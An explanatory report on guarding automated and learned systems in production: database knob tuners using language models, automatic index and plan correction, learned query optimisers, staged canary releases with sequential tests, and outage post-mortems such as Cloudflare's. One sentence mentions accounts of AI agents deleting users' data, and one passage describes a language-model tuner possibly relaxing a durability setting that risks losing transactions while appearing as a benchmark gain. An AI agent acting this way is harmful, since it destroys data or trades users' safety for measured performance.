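In a talk about its commercial service, OtterTune said that tuning production databases safely is more than a machine learning problem. It said such a service also needs, among other things, limits on each knob, set times for tuning and explanations of its recommendations. Limits on each knob would have prevented some of the memory failures above, but not those in which several settings were reasonable individually but together used too much memory.

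### Tuners that use language models

Language models can use knowledge that earlier tuners had to learn by trial and error. According to *MCTuner* (2025), GPTuner and DB-BERT extract advice from manuals and forums to narrow the range of values to try. *L2T-Tune* (2025) uses a language model to find a good starting point, then refines the settings with reinforcement learning. Both approaches should lead to fewer bad trials, but plausible advice can still be wrong for a particular machine.

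*Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026) looks for better tuning advice in the database's source code. The paper points out that advice to shorten a delay, for example, is not enough without a safe range and the conditions under which it applies. Its system gives each rule a confidence score and updates the score as measurements come in. This helps weed out bad rules, but only after the database has tried them.

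*AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete set of checks. A language model diagnoses what is slowing the database and proposes changes to its knobs and to the operating system. A separate validator, which does not use a language model, then checks that each knob exists, that its value is within range and within the hardware's limits, and that the combination has no known conflicts. For instance, PostgreSQL will not start if one knob sets logging to the minimum while another allows the log to be sent to other servers. The validator returns rejected proposals to the model for revision.

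AgenticDB applies a change, confirms that it took effect, and runs the workload. If the database fails, a recovery component repairs the configuration or restores the last safe one, then checks that the service is available. AgentTune, an earlier tuner based on language models, filters out invalid configurations but has no comparable recovery step.

These checks establish only that a configuration is valid. AgenticDB has no equivalent of OnlineTune's lower limit, so it can detect that a valid configuration is slower than the default only by running it. It may also restart the database to apply a change. Slower configurations and restarts are acceptable in the single-server benchmarks, where AgenticDB's results were on average 118% better than the best competing tuner's, but they would be harder to accept on a live database. Most of the test runs lasted 60 seconds, too short to reveal problems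 that build up slowly, such as Oracle's gradual use of memory.

A dangerous change can also improve measured performance. MySQL's innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit controls whether the database saves each transaction to disk before reporting it as complete. Relaxing this setting usually raises throughput, but a power failure can then erase about the last second of transactions, or 10,000 of them at the rate in the earlier example. AgenticDB's language model may adjust this setting when it detects slow log writes. The validator blocks parameters on a list of known dangers, and operators should check that this one is on it, because the change would appear as an improvement under both a performance threshold and a benchmark.

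## Changing indexes and query plans with checks and automatic reversal

A database's indexes (its lookup structures) and query plans (the steps it follows to answer a query) are safer to change on a live system than many of its settings. A bad index or plan slows queries down but doesn't make their results wrong, unless the software has a bug. Each change is also a single step, and the database can compare the affected queries' running times before and after it. Engineers can therefore let a program make a change, measure the result, and reverse it if queries slow down. Removing a new index is quick, but restoring a deleted one requires rebuilding it.

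### Why a new index can slow a query

A plan regression occurs when a query becomes slower after a change, usually because the database has switched to a worse plan. The query optimiser, which picks plans, causes many slowdowns even without learning. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026) found that query optimisation was the largest source of performance regressions in open-source databases, accounting for 27% of cases.

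An optimiser estimates how many rows each step of a plan will produce, uses those estimates to work out how much work each plan will take, and picks the plan with the least. When a row estimate is much too low, a new index can make a slow plan look fast. The slow plan usually uses a nested-loop join, which takes each row from one table and looks up its matches in another. With an index, a hundred lookups take almost no time, but millions can take far longer than reading both tables once.

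In *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025) measured how often index tuning makes queries slower in Microsoft SQL Server. They ran Microsoft's index tuner on 14 sets of queries, ten of them from real customers, and counted a regression whenever a query took at least 50% longer.

| | All recommended indexes at once | One index at a time |
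|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 724 | 988 |
| Regressions | 46 (6%) | 101 (10%) |
| Total time before | 5.4 hours | 11.1 hours |
| Total time after | 2.9 hours | 15.1 hours |

When the tuner added all its indexes at once, the total time nearly halved, even though 46 queries became much slower. When it added them one at a time, the total rose by 36%. One customer's queries went from 8.7 to 13.3 hours, which accounts for more than the whole increase.

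Averages can hide such regressions. Suppose a new index makes 99 queries 10% faster and one 50 times slower. If every query originally took one second, the total rises from 100 to 139.1 seconds, which is easy to notice. But if the slowed query is a login check that went from 10 to 500 milliseconds, it adds only 0.49 seconds while the other 99 save 9.9, so the total falls by 9.5%. The total would still fall if the slowed query had originally taken anything less than about 0.2 seconds. A guard therefore needs a limit for each query as well as for the total.

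Some regressions can be caught before anyone builds the index. Wu and colleagues traced 23 of 28 significant regressions to a new, expensive nested-loop join. Their detector looks for such joins in the plan that the optimiser would use with the new index, and corrects the optimiser's row estimates with actual counts from earlier runs of the old plan. It did much better than existing machine-learning detectors, which tend to fail on databases absent from their training data. However, it covers only this pattern, and regressions in other databases may follow different ones.

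### Automatic indexing in Azure

Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service, can create and drop indexes without an administrator. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database*, by Das, Grbic and colleagues, reports that by 2019 the service was generating index recommendations for every database it hosted and applying them automatically in a large fraction of cases. It had significantly sped up hundreds of thousands of databases, according to the paper.

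The service first searches for queries that a new index might help. It does not recommend an index if adding it would push the database above 90% of its maximum size, or if the table is larger than 10 gigabytes. It waits to build the index until the processor and disks are lightly loaded. Microsoft says the service will not pause or cancel the work once it has begun, even if the load rises unexpectedly.

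After building the index, the service compares the performance of the affected queries before and after the change. This takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. The service removes the index immediately if it detects a regression, and also removes it if performance does not improve significantly.

Running times vary, so detecting a small slowdown takes many runs, and rare queries take longer to accumulate them. Suppose a query averaged 100 milliseconds before the change and 110 after it, with a standard deviation of 40 in both periods. With 400 independent runs in each period, the standard error of the difference is 40 × √(2/400), or 2.8 milliseconds. The slowdown is 3.5 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten runs in each period, the standard error is 17.9 milliseconds, and the same slowdown could easily be due to chance.

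The service removed about 11% of the indexes it created because they slowed queries, according to figures from Das and colleagues that Wu and colleagues cite. The checks evidently catch many mistakes. But Microsoft describes its tuning operations as "fully safe" for performance, which is too strong if one index in nine slows queries on a live database before the service removes it.

The consultancy Virtual-DBA describes one such reversal. A new index on a reporting database raised resource use by 3.89% overall but by 108% for the affected queries. If the other queries did not change, the affected ones had made up only about 3.6% of the load, so a check on total use alone might not have triggered the reversal.

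The service can also drop indexes that duplicate others or that no query has used for 90 days. It re-creates a dropped index if queries slow down without it. On its more expensive tiers, Azure never drops an index merely for being unused, because an index that serves only an annual report would look unused for most of the year.

If an administrator copies a recommended command and runs it by hand, the service neither validates the result nor reverses the change. By default, Azure SQL Database does not create or remove indexes automatically.

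### Testing an index before users depend on it

Meta's index manager, AIM, tests indexes on a copy of the database first. Yadav, Valluri and Zaït (2026), in *AIM*, state the limit for each query as

cost after ≤ (1 + λ) × cost before,

where λ is the largest slowdown that the operator will accept. With λ at 0.1, a login check of 10 milliseconds could rise to 11 but not to 500, whatever the other queries gained. AIM builds the candidate indexes on the copy, replays traffic from the live database, and checks whether the optimiser uses them well. Only then does it build the useful ones in production. At Meta, it has saved about 2% of the processor capacity that transaction processing needs, and about 31% of the queries it improved became at least ten times faster.

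Yadav and colleagues call this a "no regression" guarantee, but it covers only queries in the replayed traffic, which may not include a monthly report, for example. Meta therefore also monitors the average processor time of each type of query on the live databases, and flags an automatically created index for removal if a query slows down. Yadav and colleagues describe this monitor as indispensable. Regressions are harder to spot in a database split across many machines, because a query may slow down on only a few of them.

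The copy also makes testing resource-intensive. *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (2026) found that testing language models' recommendations often took far more resources than producing them, largely because testing requires building the indexes.

When a new index slows down an individual query, Oracle's database reverts that query's plan and keeps the index. It builds candidate indexes but hides them from ordinary queries. It checks whether the optimiser would use them for a sample of recorded queries, then runs those queries to measure the effect. If performance improves, it makes the indexes visible to all queries. For any tested query that became slower, it creates a plan baseline, a record of approved plans that prevents the query from using the slower plan.

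This seems better than Azure's response when an index helps many queries and harms one. But the baseline protects only queries in the tested sample, and Oracle waits 30 days before testing the same query again, by which time the data may have changed considerably. The baseline also doesn't help inserts and updates, which must maintain the index whatever plan they use.

### Returning to the last good plan

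A database can switch a query to a worse plan even without a new index, for instance after it updates its statistics about the data. The best plan may also depend on the value in the query. Looking up each order through an index is fast for a customer with five orders but slow for one with a million. If the database reuses the first customer's plan for the second, the second query may take far longer than necessary.

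SQL Server records the plans each query has used and can force a return to the last good one. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* gives the calculation behind the decision, which amounts to

gain = (n₁ + n₂) × (t₂ − t₁).

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recorded runs under the old and new plans, and t₁ and t₂ are the average processor times per run. The database forces the old plan if the gain exceeds 10 seconds or if the new plan causes more errors. In Microsoft's example, a query went from 3 to 46 milliseconds and the gain was 11.59 seconds, which implies about 270 runs. A query that slowed from 10 to 500 milliseconds would need 21 runs to exceed the threshold. The threshold keeps the database from intervening over trivial losses, but it also means that the database doesn't correct some queries that slowed badly but rarely run.

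The database then checks whether the forced plan is better than the one it replaced. If it isn't, the database stops forcing it and prepares a new plan. A successful correction lasts until the database has to prepare the query again, for example after a statistics update. If the server restarts before the check is complete, the database stops forcing the plan as a precaution.

Forcing a plan may not reproduce it exactly, and Microsoft warns that the result is occasionally much worse. An old plan may also depend on an index that no longer exists. A program that removes unused indexes can delete one that a query's old plan needs while the query is temporarily using another plan. Azure turns plan correction on by default, and administrators can switch it off for a single query where it does harm.

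### Learning which hints to give

Plan correction can only return to a plan that the database has already used, whereas learned query optimisers try to find better ones. *Bao* (2020) describes a cautious design that keeps the existing optimiser and chooses among sets of hints, such as an instruction to avoid nested-loop joins. The existing optimiser produces a plan for each set, a neural network predicts how well each plan will perform, and the system runs the plan with the best prediction.

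Bao learns from the results, so it also has to explore. It uses Thompson sampling, which picks a model at random, favoring those that better fit the results so far, and follows that model's prediction. With few results, the models' predictions differ, so Bao tries different hints. As results accumulate, the predictions converge on the same choice.

Every plan still comes from an optimiser that engineers have tested for years, so the learned part can't produce a plan that gives wrong answers, but it can produce a very slow one. A hint that forbids nested-loop joins may force the database to read ten million rows to find one. In tests on 146 queries, *Lero* (2023) found that one query took 1,276 seconds longer with Bao than with PostgreSQL's own optimiser. The paper introduces a rival system, also called Lero, that ranks plans against each other. Its largest slowdown was 246 seconds.

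Lero was not reliable everywhere either. When *LQRS* (2025) compared learned optimisers on Spark SQL, a system for processing large data sets, Lero took nearly six times as long as the default on one benchmark and a third as long on another. Both comparisons come from papers that promote a competing system, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but both show that the same learned optimiser can be much better or much worse than the default, depending on the queries.

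For queries that only read data, a time limit would cap the delay caused by a bad learned plan. If a query normally takes 10 seconds, the database could stop the learned plan after 20 seconds and run the usual plan instead. The query would then take about 30 seconds at worst, provided the usual plan still takes about 10.

### Offline trials at Microsoft

Microsoft adapted Bao's approach for SCOPE, an internal system that runs hundreds of thousands of data-processing jobs a day. Bao chose among 48 sets of hints, but SCOPE's optimiser has 256 rules that can each be on or off, which gives 2²⁵⁶ combinations. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which makes the problem manageable by changing at most one rule for each job. It does this only for jobs that recur with new data, which make up more than 60% of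 the total. A single change is easy to explain and to reverse if a customer complains. *HERO* (2024) points out that limiting changes to one rule also reduces the possible gain.

QO-Advisor works through a day's records offline. For each job, it finds the rules that could affect the plan, an average of about ten, and a learned policy picks one to change. The optimiser then recompiles the job with that change. In one day's sample of 3,552 jobs, the estimated cost fell for 35%, stayed the same for 32% and rose for 20%, while 14% failed to compile. Only jobs with a lower estimate move to the next step, so this check rejected about two-thirds of the changes.

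The estimates alone are a poor guide, since over 40% of jobs with large predicted savings took longer. The next step is therefore flighting, Microsoft's term for rerunning a job outside production with the old and new settings. Flighting is the most resource-intensive step, so QO-Advisor tests one job of each type and starts with those that have the lowest estimated costs. The estimates still help keep terrible plans out of these trials. In a test that made no use of them, flighting was still unfinished after three days, compared with the half day it took when they were used.

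Even a measured improvement may be noise. Zhang and colleagues ran the same jobs ten times with identical settings, and more than 90% of them varied in running time by over 5%. When they chose changes from a single comparison, more than 40% of the jobs did worse than the default a week later. The amounts of data a job reads and writes vary much less, so QO-Advisor uses a simple statistical model to predict the saving in computing time from those amounts. It accepts a change only if the predicted saving is at least 10%. In a test on 150 jobs, 85% of those that passed saved at least 10% of their computing time, and 91% saved at least some.

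For 70 jobs with accepted changes, pre-production trials gave these results:

| | Total change | Worst job |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time (processor and disk) | 14.3% less | About 15% more |
| Running time | 8.9% less | About 45% more |

In an earlier version that picked changes at random and did not validate them, the worst job had used twice as much computing time. Validation helped, but it was designed to save computing time, and about a fifth of the jobs still took longer to finish. An operator whose jobs have deadlines would need to validate running time too, even though measurements of it are noisy.

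The overall saving is also smaller than the savings in the table. The system typically changes only about 5% of distinct jobs, so if those jobs are of average size, it saves around 0.7% across the workload. Microsoft nevertheless turned the system on by default for this workload in November 2021. Zhang and colleagues left detecting regressions in later production runs to future work, so this version relied almost entirely on checks before release. They warn that regressions in even 1% of jobs could overwhelm the support team.

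### Putting a bound on a learned prediction

Some researchers add a filter between the learned optimiser and the database. Eraser (Lianggui Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses such a filter to eliminate regressions. *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization* (2025) instead calculates an upper limit on how long a plan will take.

Conformal prediction derives the limit from past errors. In the basic method, an engineer runs n queries that the model has not trained on and subtracts each predicted time from the actual one. Let C be the error that ranks (n + 1)(1 − δ) from the bottom, rounded up. For the next query,

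probability(actual time ≤ predicted time + C) ≥ 1 − δ.

With 99 test queries and δ at 0.1, C is the 90th smallest error. If C is two seconds and the model predicts that a plan will take five, the plan will finish within seven seconds with at least 90% probability. The database could use the plan if seven seconds is acceptable and keep the default otherwise.

This works with any model, however inaccurate, because a bad model produces a large C. But it assumes that the new query and the test queries are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new application or a fast-growing table breaks this assumption. Testing on typical plans and then applying the limit to the plan with the lowest predicted time also breaks it, because the model is more likely to have underestimated that plan's time. The engineer should choose the test plans in the same way as the live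 ones.

The 2025 paper reports that an adaptive version kept its confidence levels when conditions changed, and that using the limits to choose plans cut total running time by 9.96%. Even when the guarantee holds, one query in ten may exceed its limit, by any amount. The basic guarantee doesn't spread these failures evenly, so they could all affect one customer or one important report. The method reduces the number of bad plans that reach users, but the database still needs to limit each query's running time.

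### What reversal cannot repair

Dropping a bad index restores the speed of later queries but doesn't undo earlier failures. If a login check slows from 10 to 500 milliseconds and runs 20 times a second, it needs ten processor cores instead of a fifth of one. A small server would be overloaded within seconds, well before a 30-minute validation period ended. If users' programs then retried their unanswered requests, the overload could become a metastable failure, which would continue after the index was gone. A database that changes its own indexes therefore also needs an alarm on total load that does not wait for the statistical comparison.

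An index can also slow queries that never use it. Every insert into the table takes a little longer, and the index takes up memory that could hold other data. The slowdown may be spread over thousands of queries and be too small to detect in any one of them.

The statistics created with a new index can cause further changes, because the optimiser uses them for other plans. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the new index and statistics together made a query slower, but the statistics alone made it slower still, so dropping only the index would have made the query worse. A complete reversal has to restore everything the tuner changed, including the statistics.

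The comparison can be wrong if the workload changes during the trial. Suppose a shop adds an index on Thursday and starts a sale on Friday. Queries slow down because the site is busy, and the service may remove a useful index. If traffic falls instead, it may keep a harmful one. Processor time per query is less sensitive to traffic than response time, but it still rises when a query has more rows to read. A fairer test would run the old and new versions side by side on identical traffic, as Meta did when it compared AIM's indexes with its administrators' indexes. This requires a second machine, and the test traffic would still have to include the monthly report.

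## Releasing a learned policy in stages

An index change affects one database, but a new learned policy may run on thousands of servers or in millions of video players. A fault that testing missed could reach all of them within minutes. Operators reduce this risk by releasing the policy in stages and deciding beforehand what would make them stop the rollout.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order for releasing a policy. Engineers test the policy on recorded data and in simulators, then run it in shadow mode, where it makes decisions on live inputs but another controller acts. They follow this with a canary rollout and then a full release. The table applies this order to a policy that divides requests among servers. The numbers are illustrative, since each service has its own objectives.

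| Stage | Live traffic under the new policy | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | None | It breaks a hard invariant or does worse than the old rule on an important workload |
| Shadow mode, one week | None | It crashes, proposes a forbidden action or often decides too late |
| Canary, one day | 1% | It causes significantly more errors or delay than the old rule, or the service misses its objective |
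| Wider stages, several days each | 10%, then 50% | Any canary limit is broken, or users still on the old rule get worse service as the share grows |
| Full release | 99% | It does worse than the old rule on the last 1%, or the service misses its objective |

Stopping means giving the traffic back to the old rule, so that rule has to stay installed and ready at every stage.

### Replay and shadow mode

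Replay is harder than it sounds, because a log records only what followed the old policy's actions. Suppose a video player chose 1 megabit per second where the new policy would have chosen 3. The log doesn't show whether playback would then have stalled. A simulator can estimate this from the recorded network speeds. Alternatively, if the old policy chose partly at random, engineers can estimate the new policy's reward for a single decision as the average of

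r × π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

where r is the reward that followed action a in state s, and the two π terms are the probabilities that each policy takes that action. If the old policy chose the high bitrate 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 60% of the time, each record of that choice counts three times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a production system that logs these probabilities and applies such a correction when it learns.

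The correction works poorly for long sequences because the weights multiply. Ten such choices in a row have a weight of about 59,000, so a few records can determine the whole estimate. It also fails if the old policy never took the action in question. Most hand-written rules always make the same choice in the same state, so their logs contain little evidence about alternatives.

Shadow mode tests whether the policy works with live inputs on live machines. It can reveal crashes, late decisions, missing measurements and impossible actions without affecting users. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes safeguards the company introduced in the first half of 2025 and reports that more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning now include shadow tests, which compare the new model's outputs with the live model's.

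*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) describes how the gaming platform Roblox released a new search model in stages. The model first ran in shadow mode for a week, answering 99% of requests within 400 milliseconds with the help of a cache, and no requests failed. Roblox then used only one of the model's outputs, a set of extra search queries, and left the rest of the search system unchanged. In a four-day comparison with 10% of users in each group, game plays that began with a search rose by 0.34% per user. A small user group limits how many people a failure reaches, and starting with one output also limits what the failure can do.

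Shadow mode cannot show the consequences of the policy's decisions. A collapse like Orca's could not develop, because Cubic, not the learned controller, would set the actual window. The log might still contain a long run of proposals to cut a healthy window, so engineers should check both the average disagreement and long runs of disagreement in one direction.

A shadow copy can also disturb the live system. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a test system that receives copies of live requests and shares a cache with production. The cache sees each request twice, so its hit rate is higher than normal and the performance figures look better than they should.

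### What a canary can detect

Google defines canarying as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, and evaluating it. The machines or users with the change are the canary, and the control group keeps the old version. If a new version fails 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. An increase that small is easy to miss on a graph of total errors, so the monitor has to count errors separately for each version.

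The traffic needed to detect a fault depends mostly on the fault's size. Let p be the normal error rate and q the higher rate that the operator wants to detect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (its power), each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

requests. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 23,500. A service with 1,000 requests a second sends ten a second to a 1% canary, which reaches that number in 39 minutes. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.11%, n is about 1.65 million, and the same canary would need 46 hours. The formula assumes that requests fail independently. If most errors come from a few users, the canary has to run longer.

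Rare failures are a bigger problem. If a policy fails once in a million requests, the chance that a canary of 100,000 requests contains no failure is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. The canary would need about three million requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. After full release, the same service would have about 86 such failures a day. That may be acceptable if each failure only delays a request, but not if each one deletes a table. A canary therefore can't replace a guard that blocks such actions.

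Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* treats the canary as a check for severe faults, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaves subtler comparisons to stages with 10% or more of users. Google adds that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at night may miss them. It also suggests using no more than about a dozen measures. Even with twelve independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless release would fail at least one test 46% of the time.

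The stopping rule also needs absolute limits, such as the service-level objective, because comparing the canary with the control group can miss problems that affect both. If a new policy overloads a database that both groups use, both slow down and the comparison may show no difference. Google's automated canary service checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group and does not try to establish whether either is healthy, according to ACM Queue (2018).

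### Checking the results more than once

The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the operator examines the results once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. A monitor usually checks a canary every few minutes so that it can stop a bad release early, and each check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. This is less than the 40% that independent checks would give, because each check reuses the earlier data. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

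Peeking at results also misleads operators who are hoping for an improvement. If they stop the test as soon as the new policy appears better, they will release some policies that make no difference.

Sequential tests correct for repeated checks, and Spotify describes two main kinds. A group sequential test fixes the number of checks in advance and divides the permitted false-alarm rate among them. For example, with five evenly spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall rate at 5%. An always-valid test allows any number of checks at any time, which suits a monitor that receives data continuously.

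Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* develops always-valid tests for counts, such as the number of errors from each software version. In a simplified example, the canary and the control group are the same size, and the operator worries that the new policy doubles the error rate. Each error is equally likely to come from either group if the policies are equally good, but has a two-thirds chance of coming from the canary if the rate has doubled. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 4/3 for each canary error and by 2/3 for each control error, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

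When the policies are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often anyone looks. If the new policy is completely broken and all the errors come from the canary, the alarm sounds after 11 errors. If the error rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the alarm takes about 55 errors on average, or roughly 18,000 requests in each group.

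Netflix has used sequential tests to catch faulty releases, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022). In the paper's example, based on how long videos take to start, removing the variation that other measurements can predict shortens the test.

### When simulated gains vanish

Live comparisons are worth this effort because simulated results can be badly misleading. The best evidence comes from Puffer, a free website that streams live television. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning in situ* to compare five ways of choosing video bitrates, including Pensieve and a buffer-based rule. The site randomly assigned each session to an algorithm without telling viewers which one. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing.

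Even that much data left considerable uncertainty. Only 4% of the streams stalled at all, so a few bad connections could change an algorithm's average. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of viewing to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of about that size after live tests lasting only hours or days.

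| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based rule | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 |

Pensieve appeared to stall less than the buffer-based rule, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its picture quality was lower. In an emulator, though, it had stalled the least of all the algorithms. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve, which is designed to maximise bitrate, whereas Puffer's version of the buffer-based rule could choose chunks by their measured picture quality. Still, the result is consistent with Rotman and colleagues' finding that Pensieve does worse than the buffer-based rule on unfamiliar networks.

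Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on network speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers. This helped only a little, and Pensieve remained significantly worse than the buffer-based rule. Recordings of network speeds leave out much of what happens on a real connection, such as changes in round-trip time and how speed depends on chunk size.

Fugu, the researchers' own algorithm, uses a neural network only to predict how long each version of the next few chunks will take to arrive. A conventional planning algorithm then chooses among the versions. The network can learn from chunks that any algorithm has sent, so training it doesn't require experiments on viewers. Its predictions are also easy to check, since the actual arrival time is known seconds later. A monitor could use the prediction errors to decide when to switch to a fallback.

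Fugu performed much better when trained on the live system. The version trained on Puffer's data had the best picture quality and stalled less than every other algorithm except a cautious hand-written planner, which stalled 0.12% of the time but had the worst picture quality. The version trained in the emulator did far worse with real viewers than every other algorithm in the test. These results come from a single university server, so they don't show how well a trained copy of Fugu would work elsewhere.

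Facebook's trial of learned bitrate selection was more encouraging. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network in a simulator on more than 100,000 recorded sessions from Facebook's website. In a week-long comparison of over 30 million sessions, average bitrate rose by 1.6% and stalls fell by 0.4%, though Yan and colleagues point out that the change in stalls was within the statistical noise. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. These gains are much smaller than the 12% to 25% reported for Pensieve, although the measures differ and Facebook's existing rule was already well tuned.

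Facebook never gave the neural network control of users' videos, however. The engineers noticed that its decisions followed an almost linear pattern, so they replaced it with the formula

target bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × stored video + c,

and had the player choose the highest available bitrate below the target. In simulation, this increased average stalling by 0.8% and the 95th percentile by 8.9%. In return, engineers could read the whole policy and check it before release. The trial is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can find a better rule, but it says little about how a neural network would behave in the same position.

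### When the canary and control group share a link

A canary comparison assumes that the new policy doesn't affect the control group. This is often false in networks, because both groups may send data over the same congested link. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, show how misleading the comparison can then be. Let T(p) be the average performance of users with the new policy when it has a share p of the traffic, and C(p) the average for everyone else. A canary measures

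T(p) − C(p),

but the operator needs to know

T(1) − C(0),

the difference between giving everyone the new policy and giving it to no one.

In one laboratory test, ten applications shared a link of 10 gigabits per second, and the new policy was to open two connections instead of one. If one application does this, the link carries 11 connections at about 0.91 gigabits per second each. That application gets 1.82 and the others get 0.91, so the new policy appears to double the speed. If all ten do it, each gets 1 gigabit per second, the same as before. Spang and colleagues found that the proportion of data resent after losses also tripled when all ten switched, although the canary and control groups resent data at equal rates whenever only some applications had switched.

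A congestion controller's performance also depends on how many other connections use it. When one of ten connections used BBR and the rest used Cubic, BBR looked far better, and the reverse was true when one used Cubic and the rest used BBR. Throughput was the same whether all ten used BBR or all ten used Cubic. A learned controller that ignores packet losses could likewise do well at 1% of traffic because the other 99% slows down. It would lose that advantage at 100%, when no connections would slow down to make room for it.

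Tests with one connection per link, such as ReGuard's tests of Sage, cannot show this. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) notes that Orca's designers also sent a single connection over real internet paths, and that it is unclear whether the connection met any congestion.

The bias can also make a good policy look bad. During the pandemic, Netflix limited video bitrates to reduce congestion. Spang and colleagues tested the limit on two links that were busy every evening, applying it to 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other. Within each link, sessions with the limit had about 5% lower throughput than those without it. But comparing the two links showed that the limit raised throughput by 12%. It had relieved congestion for all sessions on the link, including those without the limit, so the benefit did not show up in comparisons within a link. The two links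 were not identical, but they had been similar in most respects the week before.

Few operators have such a pair of links. Netflix found only one suitable pair among thousands. An easier check is to compare the control group's performance at the 1%, 10% and 50% stages of the release. If it changes, the policy is probably affecting the control group, unless traffic has changed for some other reason.

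A switchback experiment deals with this better. The operator gives nearly all traffic on one network to the new policy on some days and to the old rule on others, in random order. Spang and colleagues simulated this with their Netflix data and got estimates close to those from the paired links. A single switch from old to new was less accurate because it mixed the policy's effect with the difference between weekdays and weekends. But a switchback exposes a whole network to the new policy for a day at a time, so it should come after a successful canary and start on a network where a day of poor performance is tolerable.

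Interference is probably less of a concern in Microsoft's test of Teams calls, since most callers are likely limited by their own home or mobile connection. It matters a great deal for a load balancer, because even a 1% canary sends requests to the same servers as the rest of the traffic.

### Policies that change after release

Staged release also assumes that the fully deployed policy is the same one that passed the canary. A policy that keeps learning may be quite different a week later. The simplest solution is to stop the live policy from learning, train new versions separately and treat each one as a new release. Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly, so it includes shadow tests in the retraining process by default. New versions start with a small share of traffic, and the system restores the previous version if errors, delays or processor use exceed their limits.

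If a policy is retrained and replaced every day, no version can run in the two-day canary needed to detect small increases in errors. Operators should first check whether such frequent updates are useful. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day, but in a randomised comparison the retrained version did no better than versions several months old. For a system like that, monthly releases with longer canaries would be safer and would probably perform just as well.

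If the policy has to learn while in control, a canary can test only the learning method and its guards. The operator then needs to keep the monitor and fallback active permanently, and should save copies of the policy at regular intervals so that a rollback can restore a known version. The operator may also need to roll back the training data, because otherwise the next version will learn from whatever the faulty policy did.

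## Outages and data losses, and which guard was missing

Staged release protects a system only from changes that go through the stages. Several recent outages began with a data file or settings update that skipped the stages and reached every machine within seconds. None of these outages came from a learned policy's bad decision, but a learned policy relies on the same data files, release systems and recovery tools, so its envelope needs the guards that these operators lacked. The operators' post-mortems usually give enough detail to identify the missing guards. Accounts of AI agents deleting data are less complete, and many come from the people whose data was lost.

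### An oversized file for Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. A machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model reads a feature file, which lists the traits it uses to make predictions. Cloudflare's software generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

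The outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that builds the model's feature file listed a table's columns without specifying a database. After the change, it returned columns from two copies of the table instead of one, so the file contained duplicate features. The software that routes traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and when it read a longer list, it crashed instead of rejecting the file. The model normally used only about 60 features, so doubling them would not have exceeded the limit, and Cloudflare's post-mortem doesn't fully explain how the file did.

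Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually, but this gave little protection because each bad file still went to the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time.

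The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Engineers restored an earlier version of the file at 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. The outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes.

The fault lay in a guard rather than the model. The 200-feature limit was meant to cap memory use, but it had no fallback. If the software had kept the previous file, traffic would have continued with a slightly outdated bot detector. Cloudflare's older routing software did keep running, but it gave every request a default score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots turned away many real visitors.

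The failure also made recovery harder. Customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel could not change their settings, because logging in required Turnstile, a test that distinguishes people from bots, and Turnstile had failed too. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the control panel until about 15:30.

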